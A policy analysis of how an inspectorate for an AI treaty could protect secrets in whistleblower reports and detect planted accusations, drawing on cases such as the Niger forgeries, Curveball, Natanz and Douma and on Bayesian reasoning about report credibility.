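That would limit the number of disputes but would not protect the secrets in a forwarded file. The adversary would also learn that someone at a particular site was willing to talk, and might try to recruit that person. It could even report that its satellites had confirmed an accusation it had planted itself.

An inspectorate can get some of the same help without revealing what it is investigating. It could buy commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, or ask a state for pictures of a whole region instead of one building. But it would lose access to the adversary's secret sources, which may be the only ones that can confirm a small indoor violation.

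### Protecting the chip designs in version 2

In version 2, the inspectorate needs the delivery records and the electricity bills, but the engineer's government is entitled to ask what will happen to the chip designs.

A ban on tasking, which means asking a source to gather more information, stops a curious inspector from asking a whistleblower for missing drawings. It also protects her from looking like a spy. *Crowd-Sourcing the Treaty Verification Problem* (Aftergood, 2015) quotes a warning from JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the American government, against encouraging people to gather data in ways that others might see as espionage. But the ban can delay an inspection. If her delivery records stop in March, inspectors cannot send her back for April's, and the state may move the chips before the inspectors have a strong enough case to inspect.

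An inspectorate would keep out most of the designs if it collected only information about the violation. Its form could ask the whistleblower where the site is, what she saw, when she saw it and how she knows, and tell her not to attach anything else. She may attach the whole folder anyway, and then someone has to open it to find out what to remove. Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that the evidence of compliance can be separated from the secrets and the inspected state can confirm what the inspectors kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

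A strict filter could also remove proof. If the treaty counts only chips above a certain performance, a chip's design may be the best evidence that it counts. The screener should therefore be able to keep one page that settles whether the chip counts and reject the rest.

Once the inspectorate has the designs, it can seal or destroy them. Destroying them protects them better, since, as Daley points out, future AI systems may be able to infer more from stored data than today's can. But if the designs were forged, the destroyed pages could have contained a mistake that an innocent state needed to expose the forger. The inspectorate loses little by sealing the pages until the investigation ends and then destroying them. A neutral auditor should confirm the destruction in annual totals, because the government could learn from a certificate for a particular file that somebody had sent it.

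Destroying sensitive material keeps it from foreign intelligence services only if no copies have left the inspectorate. In a news report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, a participant in UNSCOM's eavesdropping said his team would "dump" anything about Saddam Hussein's personal safety. But the foreign services that decoded the recordings already had them.

Separating staff by nationality would keep the file away from citizens of the accused state and its main rivals. Of all the safeguards, this one probably has the most serious drawbacks. If the accused state is China and its rival is the United States, the rule excludes people from the two countries with the most experience of advanced AI. The remaining experts will be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may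 earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate short of experts will be tempted to borrow them from governments, as UNSCOM did.

Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Ritter was American, and the FBI investigated whether he had passed secrets to Israel. He denied wrongdoing and said his superiors and the American government had approved his work. A narrower rule would let the excluded experts answer technical questions about a page without seeing the rest of the file or learning the page's source. They might miss a clue elsewhere in the file, but the inspectorate could still use most of their knowledge.

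An audit of access would record who opened the file, when, and what they copied. It would do little to hinder detection of violations unless it made inspectors afraid to look at old cases. The "need-to-know" rules that usually accompany an audit hinder detection more, because two inspectors may each hold half of the evidence about the same company and never find out. UNMOVIC planned weekly meetings of senior staff partly to prevent this. An audit also reveals a theft only afterwards, when the rival already has the designs.

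None of these measures would protect the designs under Article X of the draft superintelligence treaty as it stands, because it requires every file to be forwarded to the United States and China. The inspectorate's rules on copying and destruction would not bind either government's staff. The drafters could instead require the technical body to share only the evidence of the violation, after removing surplus information and anything that might identify the reporter. Washington and Beijing would then have less to compare with their own intelligence, and some true reports might go unconfirmed.

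## How false accusations are planted

An inspectorate that shares less with rival governments also gets less help spotting false reports. Liars and forgers have fooled organisations much larger than any AI inspectorate is likely to be, sometimes with very crude work.

### Five forms and who gains from them

Planted reports differ in which part is false and in who benefits.

| Form | What is false | Who usually gains |
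|---|---|---|
| Forged document | The whole document | A rival that wants an inspection or a pretext for sanctions, or a seller who wants money |
| False witness | What the person claims to have seen or done | The witness, who may get asylum or money, and anyone who coached the witness |
| Altered leak | A few passages in a genuine file | An enemy of the people named in the added passages |
| True finding passed through a front | Only the origin | The intelligence service that hides its source, and the front, which gains a reputation |
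| Flood of weak reports | Many small claims, none of them worth much alone | A violator who wants the real report to get lost, or a government that wants the channel closed |

Passing a true finding through a front does not create a false accusation, but it misleads the official about who knows what. The same fact may also arrive by two routes and look like two independent reports.

A violator can also plant falsehoods about itself. A government with a hidden data centre could send the inspectorate a forged file about that site, containing a deliberate error, and then expose the error in public. Inspectors who had believed the forged file would be slow to believe a genuine one from an engineer.

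Flooding a treaty with ambiguous reports takes even less skill. Portnoy feared that a stream of them would cause one international crisis after another, until the treaty was no longer worth keeping. In *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, Sarah Jacobs Gamberini warns that Russia could undermine the data that treaty partners exchange by spreading conflicting reports, forged documents and deepfakes. She works at an American military university and writes about America's rivals, but any state could use these methods.

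### The Niger letters

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal between Iraq and Niger. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. An American presidential commission later reconstructed what happened in a report published by the US Government Printing Office.

The forged agreement first reached the CIA as a transcript, so there was no letterhead, stamp or signature to examine. It also fitted a real event, an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in February 1999.

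The papers themselves surfaced on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave them to the American embassy in Rome. State Department analysts suspected a forgery that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. CIA staff who received the papers kept no copies because the embassy had already sent the papers to the State Department. The agency's weapons analysts did not ask for them until months later. Meanwhile, the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

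The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February, warning that they might not be genuine, according to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The inspectors questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger and compared the papers with authentic letters from Niger's ministries. On 7 March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic", in a statement the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

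The mistakes were easy to find. The commission lists misspelled words, wrong titles, an out-of-date law and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that one letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

The inspectors exposed the forgery within about a month of receiving the papers. The Americans had held them for five months, and the claim had circulated for more than a year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* criticised analysts at two agencies for missing obvious flaws even after a colleague had alerted them. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke, and the Bush administration acknowledged the problem only in July, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The letters made one of the government's arguments for war more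 frightening, but it had others, and the letters did not cause the war by themselves.

Nobody has proved who made the forgeries or why. The Senate committee left that question to the FBI. The man who supplied the journalist with them was a freelance seller of information, so the forger may only have wanted money. An inspectorate that pays for reports should expect to be offered forgeries too.

### Curveball's germ trucks

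Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a young Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build trucks in which Iraq could make biological weapons hidden from inspectors. American officials called him Curveball.

Curveball's story reached Washington through several intermediaries. Drogin and Goetz (2005) report in *The Curveball Saga* that German officers questioned him in a mixture of Arabic, English and German and sent summaries in German to an American military office in Munich. That office translated them and wrote its own summaries for the CIA. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon's intelligence officers thought judging his reliability was the analysts' job, so they passed on almost a hundred reports without trying to check who he was.

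Curveball's story may have become less accurate as officials handled it. American officials believed he had witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed twelve workers, and Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations so in February 2003. German officials told Drogin and Goetz that he had only passed on rumours of an accident. An inspectorate should therefore record a reporter's exact words, so that nobody later blames her for a claim that a translator or analyst added.

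He said that trucks drove in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al Nadaf, near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Two foreign services had pointed this out by 2001. According to the commission, American analysts discounted the images and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. This explanation made evidence against his story look like more evidence of Iraqi deception.

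Other sources seemed to confirm his account. One later took back what he had said. Another had links to an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

UN inspectors searched the warehouse on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. A microbiologist climbed over a heap of corn inside and scraped residue from the floor and walls. Tests found no trace of germ weapons, and a solid wall two metres high stood where the trucks were supposed to pass. IAEA (2003) lists another visit on 28 February and identifies the site as the premises of a state seed company.

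The search took three and a half hours. After the invasion, investigators found a personnel file showing that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year the truck programme began, by his account. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA did not question him until March 2004. It withdrew his reports that May, fifteen months after the search and more than four years after the first report.

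The Iraqi defector known as Curveball was the main source for the American claim that Iraq was making biological weapons, which helped to justify the war. CIA officials thought he had lied to get a German visa, and he became much less cooperative after Germany granted him asylum. In 2011 he admitted lying but said he had done it to bring down Saddam Hussein, RFE/RL reported. Both motives may have been true. The asylum in the draft superintelligence treaty would protect people who report violations honestly, but it would also attract people who invent them to get asylum.

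### False lines in genuine files

An altered leak is harder to detect than a complete forgery because most of what an official checks is accurate. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes two operations that used altered leaks against critics of the Russian government.

On 7 October 2016 the journalist David Satter typed his password into a fake Google page, and someone copied his emails. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, which calls itself a group of pro-Russian hackers, published several of them. One was a report on an investigative journalism project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the American government funds. Someone had altered the report, removing references to Radio Liberty and lengthening its list of articles from 14 to 24. Most of the added articles were real, but they had nothing to do with the project. They described corruption around Vladimir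 Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The changes made independent Russian journalists look like Satter's paid agents, and Russian state media presented the report as proof of a CIA plot.

Citizen Lab found the changes by comparing the published version with Satter's original, and reported them seven months after the release. CyberBerkut had posted pictures of the pages instead of the file, so there was no metadata showing who had edited the document and when.

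In the other case, CyberBerkut released altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker, in November 2015. Another website later published the same stolen files without the changes, so anyone could compare the two versions. The forger had also carelessly put a sum of money in a budget table's column for approval dates and left "an" in front of a plural in one sentence.

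Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence of Russian government involvement in these operations but no proof.

Comparing the disputed document with the original, the check that worked in both cases, could force a state to reveal secrets. Satter could hand over his original, but a government accused on the basis of an altered data centre contract might have to show the inspectorate the true contract, with its prices, suppliers and chip types. A forger who already has part of a secret file could add a false line to make the owner reveal the rest. The inspectorate could reduce this danger by examining the original at the accused state's offices and taking away only a finding on whether it contains the disputed passage.

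Victims can also use false documents to protect themselves. After hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, the campaign immediately warned that some were fake. Its staff later said they had probably planted some of the fakes themselves to waste the hackers' time. That may be fair for a campaign under attack, but a government breaking a treaty could also plant fakes in its own files, so that an honest insider who copied a folder would take a few absurd pages along with the evidence.

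### Natanz: a true report with a disguised origin

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The announcement drew worldwide attention, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*. Al Bawaba reported the next day in *Opposition group* (2002) that the group had cited sources inside the Iranian government and called Natanz a plant for producing nuclear fuel.

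Natanz was real, but it was a uranium enrichment facility, which can produce material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel. An American research institute bought commercial satellite photographs and publicly identified the site's likely purpose in December, four months after the announcement.

The NCRI, an Iranian exile group, may not have discovered the Natanz site. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American intelligence had watched the construction and had given the IAEA the coordinates months before the group's press conference. ElBaradei confirmed the timing of that briefing. Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the information came from Israeli intelligence.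 The evidence that the Americans knew first is good, but no one has proven who told the exiles. In Arms Control Wonk (2007), Lewis complained that a former head of American intelligence was still crediting opponents inside Iran.

The exiles' accusation about Natanz was true, and it led to closer inspection of a site that Iran had hidden. The harm came from the reputation they gained. An October article in The Washington Times (2004) noted that the disclosure had given them credibility, although the United States and European governments listed them as terrorists. In the same article, one of their officials said that Iran needed eight to twelve months to complete a bomb. Iran produced no bomb in that time or in the two decades that followed.

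A source's record of accurate tips is weaker evidence of its reliability if it was repeating what someone else had found. An inspectorate that receives a correct tip from an exile group should still ask how the group got the information. It should also check whether a government has already supplied the same coordinates, or it may count one discovery twice.

### The Iran documents and Operation Merlin

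In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that it said came from inside Iran's nuclear programme. They described tests of high explosives and a redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's nose cone to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. More than twenty years later, Iran and its accusers still disagree about whether the documents are genuine.

According to Porter, two Israeli authors who interviewed IAEA officials in 2005 and 2006 found that some senior officials had thought from the start that a Western intelligence service had fabricated the documents. Iran pointed out that the papers lacked the security markings expected on secret files. Sceptics add that the drawings show an older nose cone, which Iran was already replacing.

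The 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, gave the sceptics a new argument. If the CIA had passed flawed bomb designs to Iran to mislead its engineers, another agency could plant designs there for inspectors to find. A jury convicted Sterling of leaking details of Operation Merlin, in which the CIA used a Russian engineer to deliver plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna in 2000. The CIA had put deliberate errors in the plans to waste Iranian scientists' time. Evidence from the trial made these details public, and two diplomats told Bloomberg that the IAEA would probably review its information on Iran.

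The IAEA replies that its case never depended on one set of papers. In 2011 it said that more than ten states had supplied information, that it had gathered more itself, and that the information as a whole was credible. Iran had admitted that some names and places in the documents were correct, but denied the weapons work. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, but that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills.

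Israeli agents removed a large archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Iran called the archive a fabrication too. But inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. An intelligence service can forge a memo about a site much more easily than it can scatter the right particles there unnoticed.

The traces support the claim that Iran hid nuclear work, but they do not show that every drawing is authentic. It seems unlikely that somebody invented the whole programme, and quite possible that some papers in the collection are false or altered. Operation Merlin shows that even a paper that inspectors find in a suspect's own files may have come from an enemy. It does not show that the CIA forged the 2005 documents, since its purpose was to mislead Iranian engineers.

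This long dispute has hurt both sides. Iran has spent years under suspicion because of papers that may be false. If the papers are genuine, the history of planted designs gave Iran a respectable reason to avoid answering questions about them.

### Douma: real dissent and state disinformation

On 7 April 2018 more than forty people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. Rescuers and residents said a helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the town. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. They had no mandate to decide who was responsible.

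Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how their organisation had handled the case. In an internal email of June 2018, one complained that managers had edited a draft so heavily that it misrepresented the evidence. He objected that it left out the low levels of certain chlorine compounds in the samples and the doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine exposure. The other, an engineer named Ian Henderson, wrote in an assessment that the two cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. Both documents leaked in 2019.

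The OPCW replied that Henderson had played only a minor part in the investigation and had not seen all the evidence. The other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters answered that managers had shut the two inspectors out of the later work and then criticised them for not knowing about it. The supporters also argued that three powerful member states needed a finding that justified the bombing. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, wanted the organisation to hear the dissenters.

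Within days of the Douma attack, Russia said that rescue workers had staged the scene with British help. Later that month it brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to say that there had been no chemical attack. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, three medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them into giving false testimony. Russia had made its claims long before the dissenters' documents leaked, and it used the documents as proof of them. Gamberini describes these efforts as part of a Russian and Syrian campaign to frustrate the OPCW's investigations.

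In January 2023 another OPCW team, this one with a mandate to name those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team had examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements and considered the theory that someone staged the attack. Russia rejected the report. The evidence now favours the OPCW's conclusion, and the medical workers' accounts weaken the case against it. But that does not show that the inspectors who disagreed in 2018 were dishonest, or that the OPCW treated them fairly.

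The disinformation worked partly because some of its material was genuine. A real engineer had written an assessment, so Russia did not have to forge one. The OPCW could also point to Russia's campaign to discredit its own critics. An AI inspectorate will have internal disagreements too, probably about what a set of chips was computing. It could remove secrets from serious dissents and publish them with its replies. A hostile state could still quote the dissents, but it would have fewer hidden disagreements to reveal.

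### What AI changes for forgers

Language models are best at correcting the kinds of mistakes that exposed older forgeries. The Niger forger got a weekday wrong and gave officials the wrong titles. An AI model can check a draft for both mistakes in seconds, and it would also remove a stray "an".

Ordinary fraud gives an idea of how quickly fakes have spread. AppZen, an American company that checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. In two studies published in 2025, people were not good at recognising AI-made voices or pictures, and generators have improved since then. In the first, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, listeners thought that a voice clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified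 AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. In the second, by Microsoft, some 12,500 people judged whether images were real and were right 62 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

Computer logs and delivery records may be the easiest to fake because they are plain text in a regular format. But there seems to be no published test of whether a model can forge the complete records of a large training run well enough to convince specialists.

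Automatic detectors help less than their makers' scores suggest. In March 2025 Chandra and colleagues tried open-source detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that had circulated online the year before. A standard measure of the detectors' accuracy was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

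Provenance marks record where a file came from. Some AI companies hide a watermark in everything their models generate. In January 2026 the magazine *WIRED* used Google's detector to show that a widely shared picture of Nicolás Maduro, whom American forces had just captured, came from Google's own AI. This method catches careless forgers, but a forger can avoid it by using a freely available model that adds no watermark.

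Some cameras instead sign each photograph with a cryptographic key, so that anyone can check whether the picture has changed. In September 2025 a photographer found that one Nikon model would sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon cancelled all the certificates it had issued for the service. Better engineering can fix that kind of fault, but the risk to a whistleblower would remain, because a signed photograph may record the camera, the time and the place, which her employer could use to find her. An inspectorate that trusted only signed pictures would be asking honest reporters to take that risk.

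### When genuine evidence looks fake

Good forgeries also help guilty governments, which can dismiss a real photograph as AI-made. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When a politician dismissed a true scandal as misinformation, support for the politician rose if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

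In September 2025 reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

A government accused of hiding a data centre could claim that the engineer's photographs are AI forgeries. Inspectors would be harder to convince than voters, because they can go and look. The excuse is most useful before an inspection, when the government is trying to persuade other states that the evidence does not justify one. Each exposed AI forgery will make the excuse more persuasive.

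### What a forged training run would have to get right

Suppose a forger wants the inspectorate to believe that a country secretly trained a forbidden model for 60 days on 20,000 H100 chips. The numbers in the file have to agree with one another. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and in practice might manage 40 percent of that, so the whole run would total about 4 × 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text it trains on). A model with 400 billion parameters could therefore have trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and a forged log that gives 40 trillion would not fit the other numbers in the file.

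An AI model can do this arithmetic, so agreement within the file proves little. The forger also has to match several kinds of outside record:

- Electricity: with servers and cooling, 20,000 chips might draw 28 megawatts, or about 40 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. The grid operator's records and the heat that satellites can see should fit.
- Chips: the serial numbers must belong to chips that the manufacturer made and that did not go somewhere else.
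- Breakdowns: Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate the forged run should have had nearly 600, with repairs, restarts and tired engineers on the night shift.
- People: the names, work rotas and door records must fit staff whom inspectors can interview.
- The model: training produces a series of saved copies, each of which should lead to the next if someone reruns the steps between them.

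Saved copies are the hardest item to forge, but it can be done. Researchers have proposed using such reruns to prove that a developer trained a model, and others have since found ways to fake the proof for much less than the cost of the training. The forger would still need a model that matches the performance reported in the file. But the reporting rules proposed by Baker and colleagues normally exclude copies of models to protect secrets, so a forger would not normally have to produce any.

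A clever forger would choose a real, lawful data centre that runs a commercial AI service, steal its genuine records and alter only the parts that show what the chips were doing. The serial numbers, the staff and most of the electricity bills would be correct, so inspectors would have to look for subtler signs. Thousands of chips that train one model together tend to pause and resume at the same moment, which makes their power use jump in a way that serving millions of separate customers does not. If the site kept no power records detailed enough to show these jumps, the accused government might be able to clear itself only by showing inspectors what the chips had been computing, which may have been the forger's aim.

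## How far to believe a report that cannot yet be checked

An inspectorate that receives such a file has to decide how seriously to take it before anyone has traced a serial number or examined the power records. Three figures determine how likely the accusation is to be true: the share of sites that violate the treaty, the share of violating sites that produce a report, and the share of compliant sites that draw a false one. Nobody has measured any of them for an AI agreement, so the figures in the examples below are only illustrations. Beri and Baker studied how an AI whistleblower office could attract reports, but deliberately did not address how it should process them.

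### Why one report leaves a 17 percent chance

Suppose 2 percent of sites violate the treaty, and the inspectorate receives reports on 30 percent of violating sites and false reports on 3 percent of compliant ones. Out of 10,000 sites, 200 violate the treaty, and 60 of those are reported. The other 9,800 comply, but 294 of them are falsely reported. Only 60 of the 354 reported sites, about 17 percent, are in violation.

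A report is ten times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one, but compliant sites outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false reports produces many of them. The chance that a reported site is in violation is therefore about 17%, which is lower than most people would guess.

The same calculation is easier with odds, which are the chance that an accusation is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the accusation were true than if it were false.

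1. Before any report, the odds of a violation are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. The report has a likelihood ratio of 30 percent divided by 3 percent, which is 10. The odds become 10 to 49, and the probability is 10/59, or about 17 percent.
3. The report contains a technical detail that is ten times likelier in a true report than in a false one. The odds become 100 to 49, and the probability is 100/149, or about 67 percent.

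An engineer's report might describe a fault in a cooling pump that the manufacturer has never made public. If any specialist could have invented that detail, it will appear about as often in false reports as in true ones, so however vivid it is, it should barely change the odds that the report is true.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure.

| Share of sites in violation | After a report | After a report with the technical detail |
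|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

An official who distrusts the accused country may start by assuming a 10 percent chance of a violation, and so believe a report that he would have set aside if it had concerned an ally. The inspectorate can limit this bias by writing down its starting estimate for each kind of site before any accusation arrives.

The absence of a report is weak evidence of compliance. On these figures, 140 of the 9,646 sites without a report are in violation, so the probability of a violation falls only from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent.

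### What a rival gains by planting more reports

Now suppose a rival plants accusations against compliant sites until 15 percent of them have drawn a false report. Violating sites still draw reports 30 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. After a report, the odds that the site is in violation are 2 to 49, a probability of about 4 percent.

An official now has much less reason to believe the engineer's file, even though the file hasn't changed. The rival's forgeries have this effect even if nobody believes them. A violator gets the same benefit by flooding the channel, as Portnoy feared.

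The rival can also make the technical detail weaker evidence. If it learns what officials look for and puts similar details in its forgeries, the detail's likelihood ratio might fall from 10 to 2 as well. The odds for a report with the detail would then be 4 to 49, a probability of less than 8 percent, compared with 67 percent before. Forgers could therefore also learn what to include from Portnoy's plan to advertise the signs of a violation in technical journals. An inspectorate could publish the general signs and keep a few specific ones secret.

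The inspectorate can also keep a separate false-report rate for people who have proven their access to the site. A thousand anonymous letters should make officials more sceptical of anonymous letters, but they give little reason to doubt someone who has shown that she works there. With a separate rate, a rival would have to recruit or deceive people with proven access to lower the value of their reports.

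### Two reports may be one report

A second report on the same site should multiply the odds by 10 again and raise the probability from 17 to 67 percent, but only if the reporters are independent. If both are repeating one hidden source, the second report would have arrived whether or not the accusation was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17 percent. Almost a hundred reports that reached Washington came from Curveball alone, and all three of the CIA's early reports on the Niger deal came from one foreign service.

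Even a small chance that two reports share a source weakens the second as evidence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the second person simply repeats the first, and that otherwise the two are independent. After a first report, a second would then follow at 37 percent of violating sites and about 13 percent of compliant ones. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore about 3 instead of 10, and the probability of a violation after both reports is 37 percent, much closer to the figure for one report than it would be if the two were certain to be independent.

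An official can look for a shared source by asking each reporter how she knows what she claims and by comparing the mistakes in their reports. Two people who saw the same hall will usually make different mistakes, so if both reports give the same wrong date for a delivery, one probably derives from the other, or both derive from a third source. Perfect agreement on minor points should also raise suspicion.

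*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) suggests that waiting for several people to make the same accusation does not always make it safer to believe. In its model, a person in power may commit offences against several victims, each of whom decides whether to report. If the punishment is large compared with the gain from an offence, committing one offence makes committing another less attractive, so each victim has reason to think the others were not harmed. But she is also more willing to report if she expects the others to. The reports then come to reflect what people expect of one another and can become almost worthless as evidence. One remedy Pei and Strulovici propose is a lighter punishment.

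A hidden data centre is a single violation that many employees can see, so if one of them has seen it, the others probably have too. But if the inspectorate ignored every lone report, employees would still wait for each other to speak, each knowing that the first to do so takes the greatest risk.

### When is a probability high enough to act?

Whether 17 percent is enough depends on what the inspectorate would do next and how much harm a mistake would cause. A needless inspection uses up staff time and goodwill and may expose lawful secrets, while a missed violation lets a forbidden project continue. If N is the harm from a needless inspection and M is the harm from a missed violation, inspecting is the better choice when the odds of a violation are higher than N to M.

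Suppose the loss from an inspection that finds nothing, N, is 20 and the loss from a missed violation, M, is 60, in whatever units the parties accept, and ignore any loss from an inspection that does find a violation. The inspectorate should then inspect if the odds of a violation are above 20 to 60, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 percent. At 17 percent, the expected loss is 0.83 × 20, or about 17, from inspecting and 0.17 × 60, or about 10, from waiting, so the inspectorate should wait. Once the technical detail has raised the probability to 67 percent, the expected loss is about 7 from inspecting and about 40 from waiting, so it should inspect.

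The inspectorate can gather other evidence while it waits. Suppose it can buy satellite images that show signs of heavy computing at 80 percent of violating sites and 10 percent of compliant ones. If the signs are there, the odds of a violation rise from 10:49 to 80:49, a probability of 62 percent, and an inspection is justified. If they are absent, the probability falls to about 4 percent and the inspectorate can leave the site alone. Using the images cuts the expected cost from about 10 to less than 4. They are therefore worth buying at any price up to about 6.5, nearly a third of the cost of a needless inspection, even though the accusation is probably false.

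Low-cost checks can also be done without the accused state knowing. They fail against a forger who accuses a busy, lawful data centre, because it looks as hot from space as an illegal one. They are also less useful after a rival has flooded the channel with false reports. If a report then has a 4 percent chance of being true, a positive result from the satellite images raises that to just under 25 percent, so the inspectorate would need a second independent check before it could justify an inspection.

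Disagreement about M, the harm from a missed violation, can change the decision to inspect. Someone who fears human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, might count a missed violation as a thousand times as bad as a needless inspection. The threshold for inspecting is then about 0.1 percent. The chance of a violation is 2 percent before anyone has reported anything, so the inspectorate should inspect every site. This argument supports routine inspections but doesn't make any particular report more believable. The accused government will insist that N, the harm from a needless inspection, is enormous. The parties should therefore agree on thresholds before the first accusation, because afterwards each will favour the values that suit it.

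### An experiment on protection and false claims

The rates of 30 and 3 percent, treated as fixed so far, depend on who decides to report, and the rules on protection and rewards influence those decisions.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes an experiment with 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in changing groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could gain 50 points by an act that harmed the third party. The employee could ask for an investigation, even if the employer had done nothing wrong. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked for one. An investigation always revealed the truth, and an employer who was caught was fined 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points.

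Half the employees were less productive than whoever would replace them, and expected to lose their jobs anyway. If a report brought protection from dismissal, they had a reason to file one whether or not the employer had done anything wrong.

The researchers ran six versions of the game, and each person played only one. The table shows the three most useful for comparison. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for less productive employees and the second for more productive ones.

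| Rule | Misbehaviour that employees reported | False reports when the employer behaved well | Reports that prosecutors investigated | Employers who misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| Protection for anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Protection only if an investigation confirms the report | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |

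Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports, but false ones rose faster. Averaged roughly over both kinds of employee, a report's likelihood ratio was 3.8 without protection and 1.6 with it. The share of reports that were true fell from 71 to 58 percent.

Because of that drop, a report made under protection no longer justified an investigation for a prosecutor who cared only about points. Prosecutors lost 20 points for a needless investigation, and ignoring real misbehaviour lost them 10 points more than investigating it, so investigating made sense only when the chance of misbehaviour was above two thirds. Many investigated anyway, especially those who had been generous in a separate game about sharing money. But protection did not reduce misbehaviour by employers. The apparent rise in misbehaviour among those with more productive employees, from 42 to 56 percent, was not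 statistically significant.

Some false reporters had little to gain. Of the 44 people who played a productive employee with a well-behaved employer under this rule, 16 never filed a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more averse to risk on average, and they seem to have used a report as insurance against dismissal, though employers almost never dismissed productive employees who stayed silent. Some applicants for asylum under an AI treaty might also make false accusations out of fear, without wishing to harm the country they accuse.

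Protecting employees only if their reports were confirmed removed most false reports and kept most true ones. But Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend this as a policy, because real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm their claims and may lose if the court makes a mistake. In another version of the game, where investigations missed 30 percent of misbehaviour, more employers misbehaved. Slightly fewer employees told the truth, but that difference could be due to chance.

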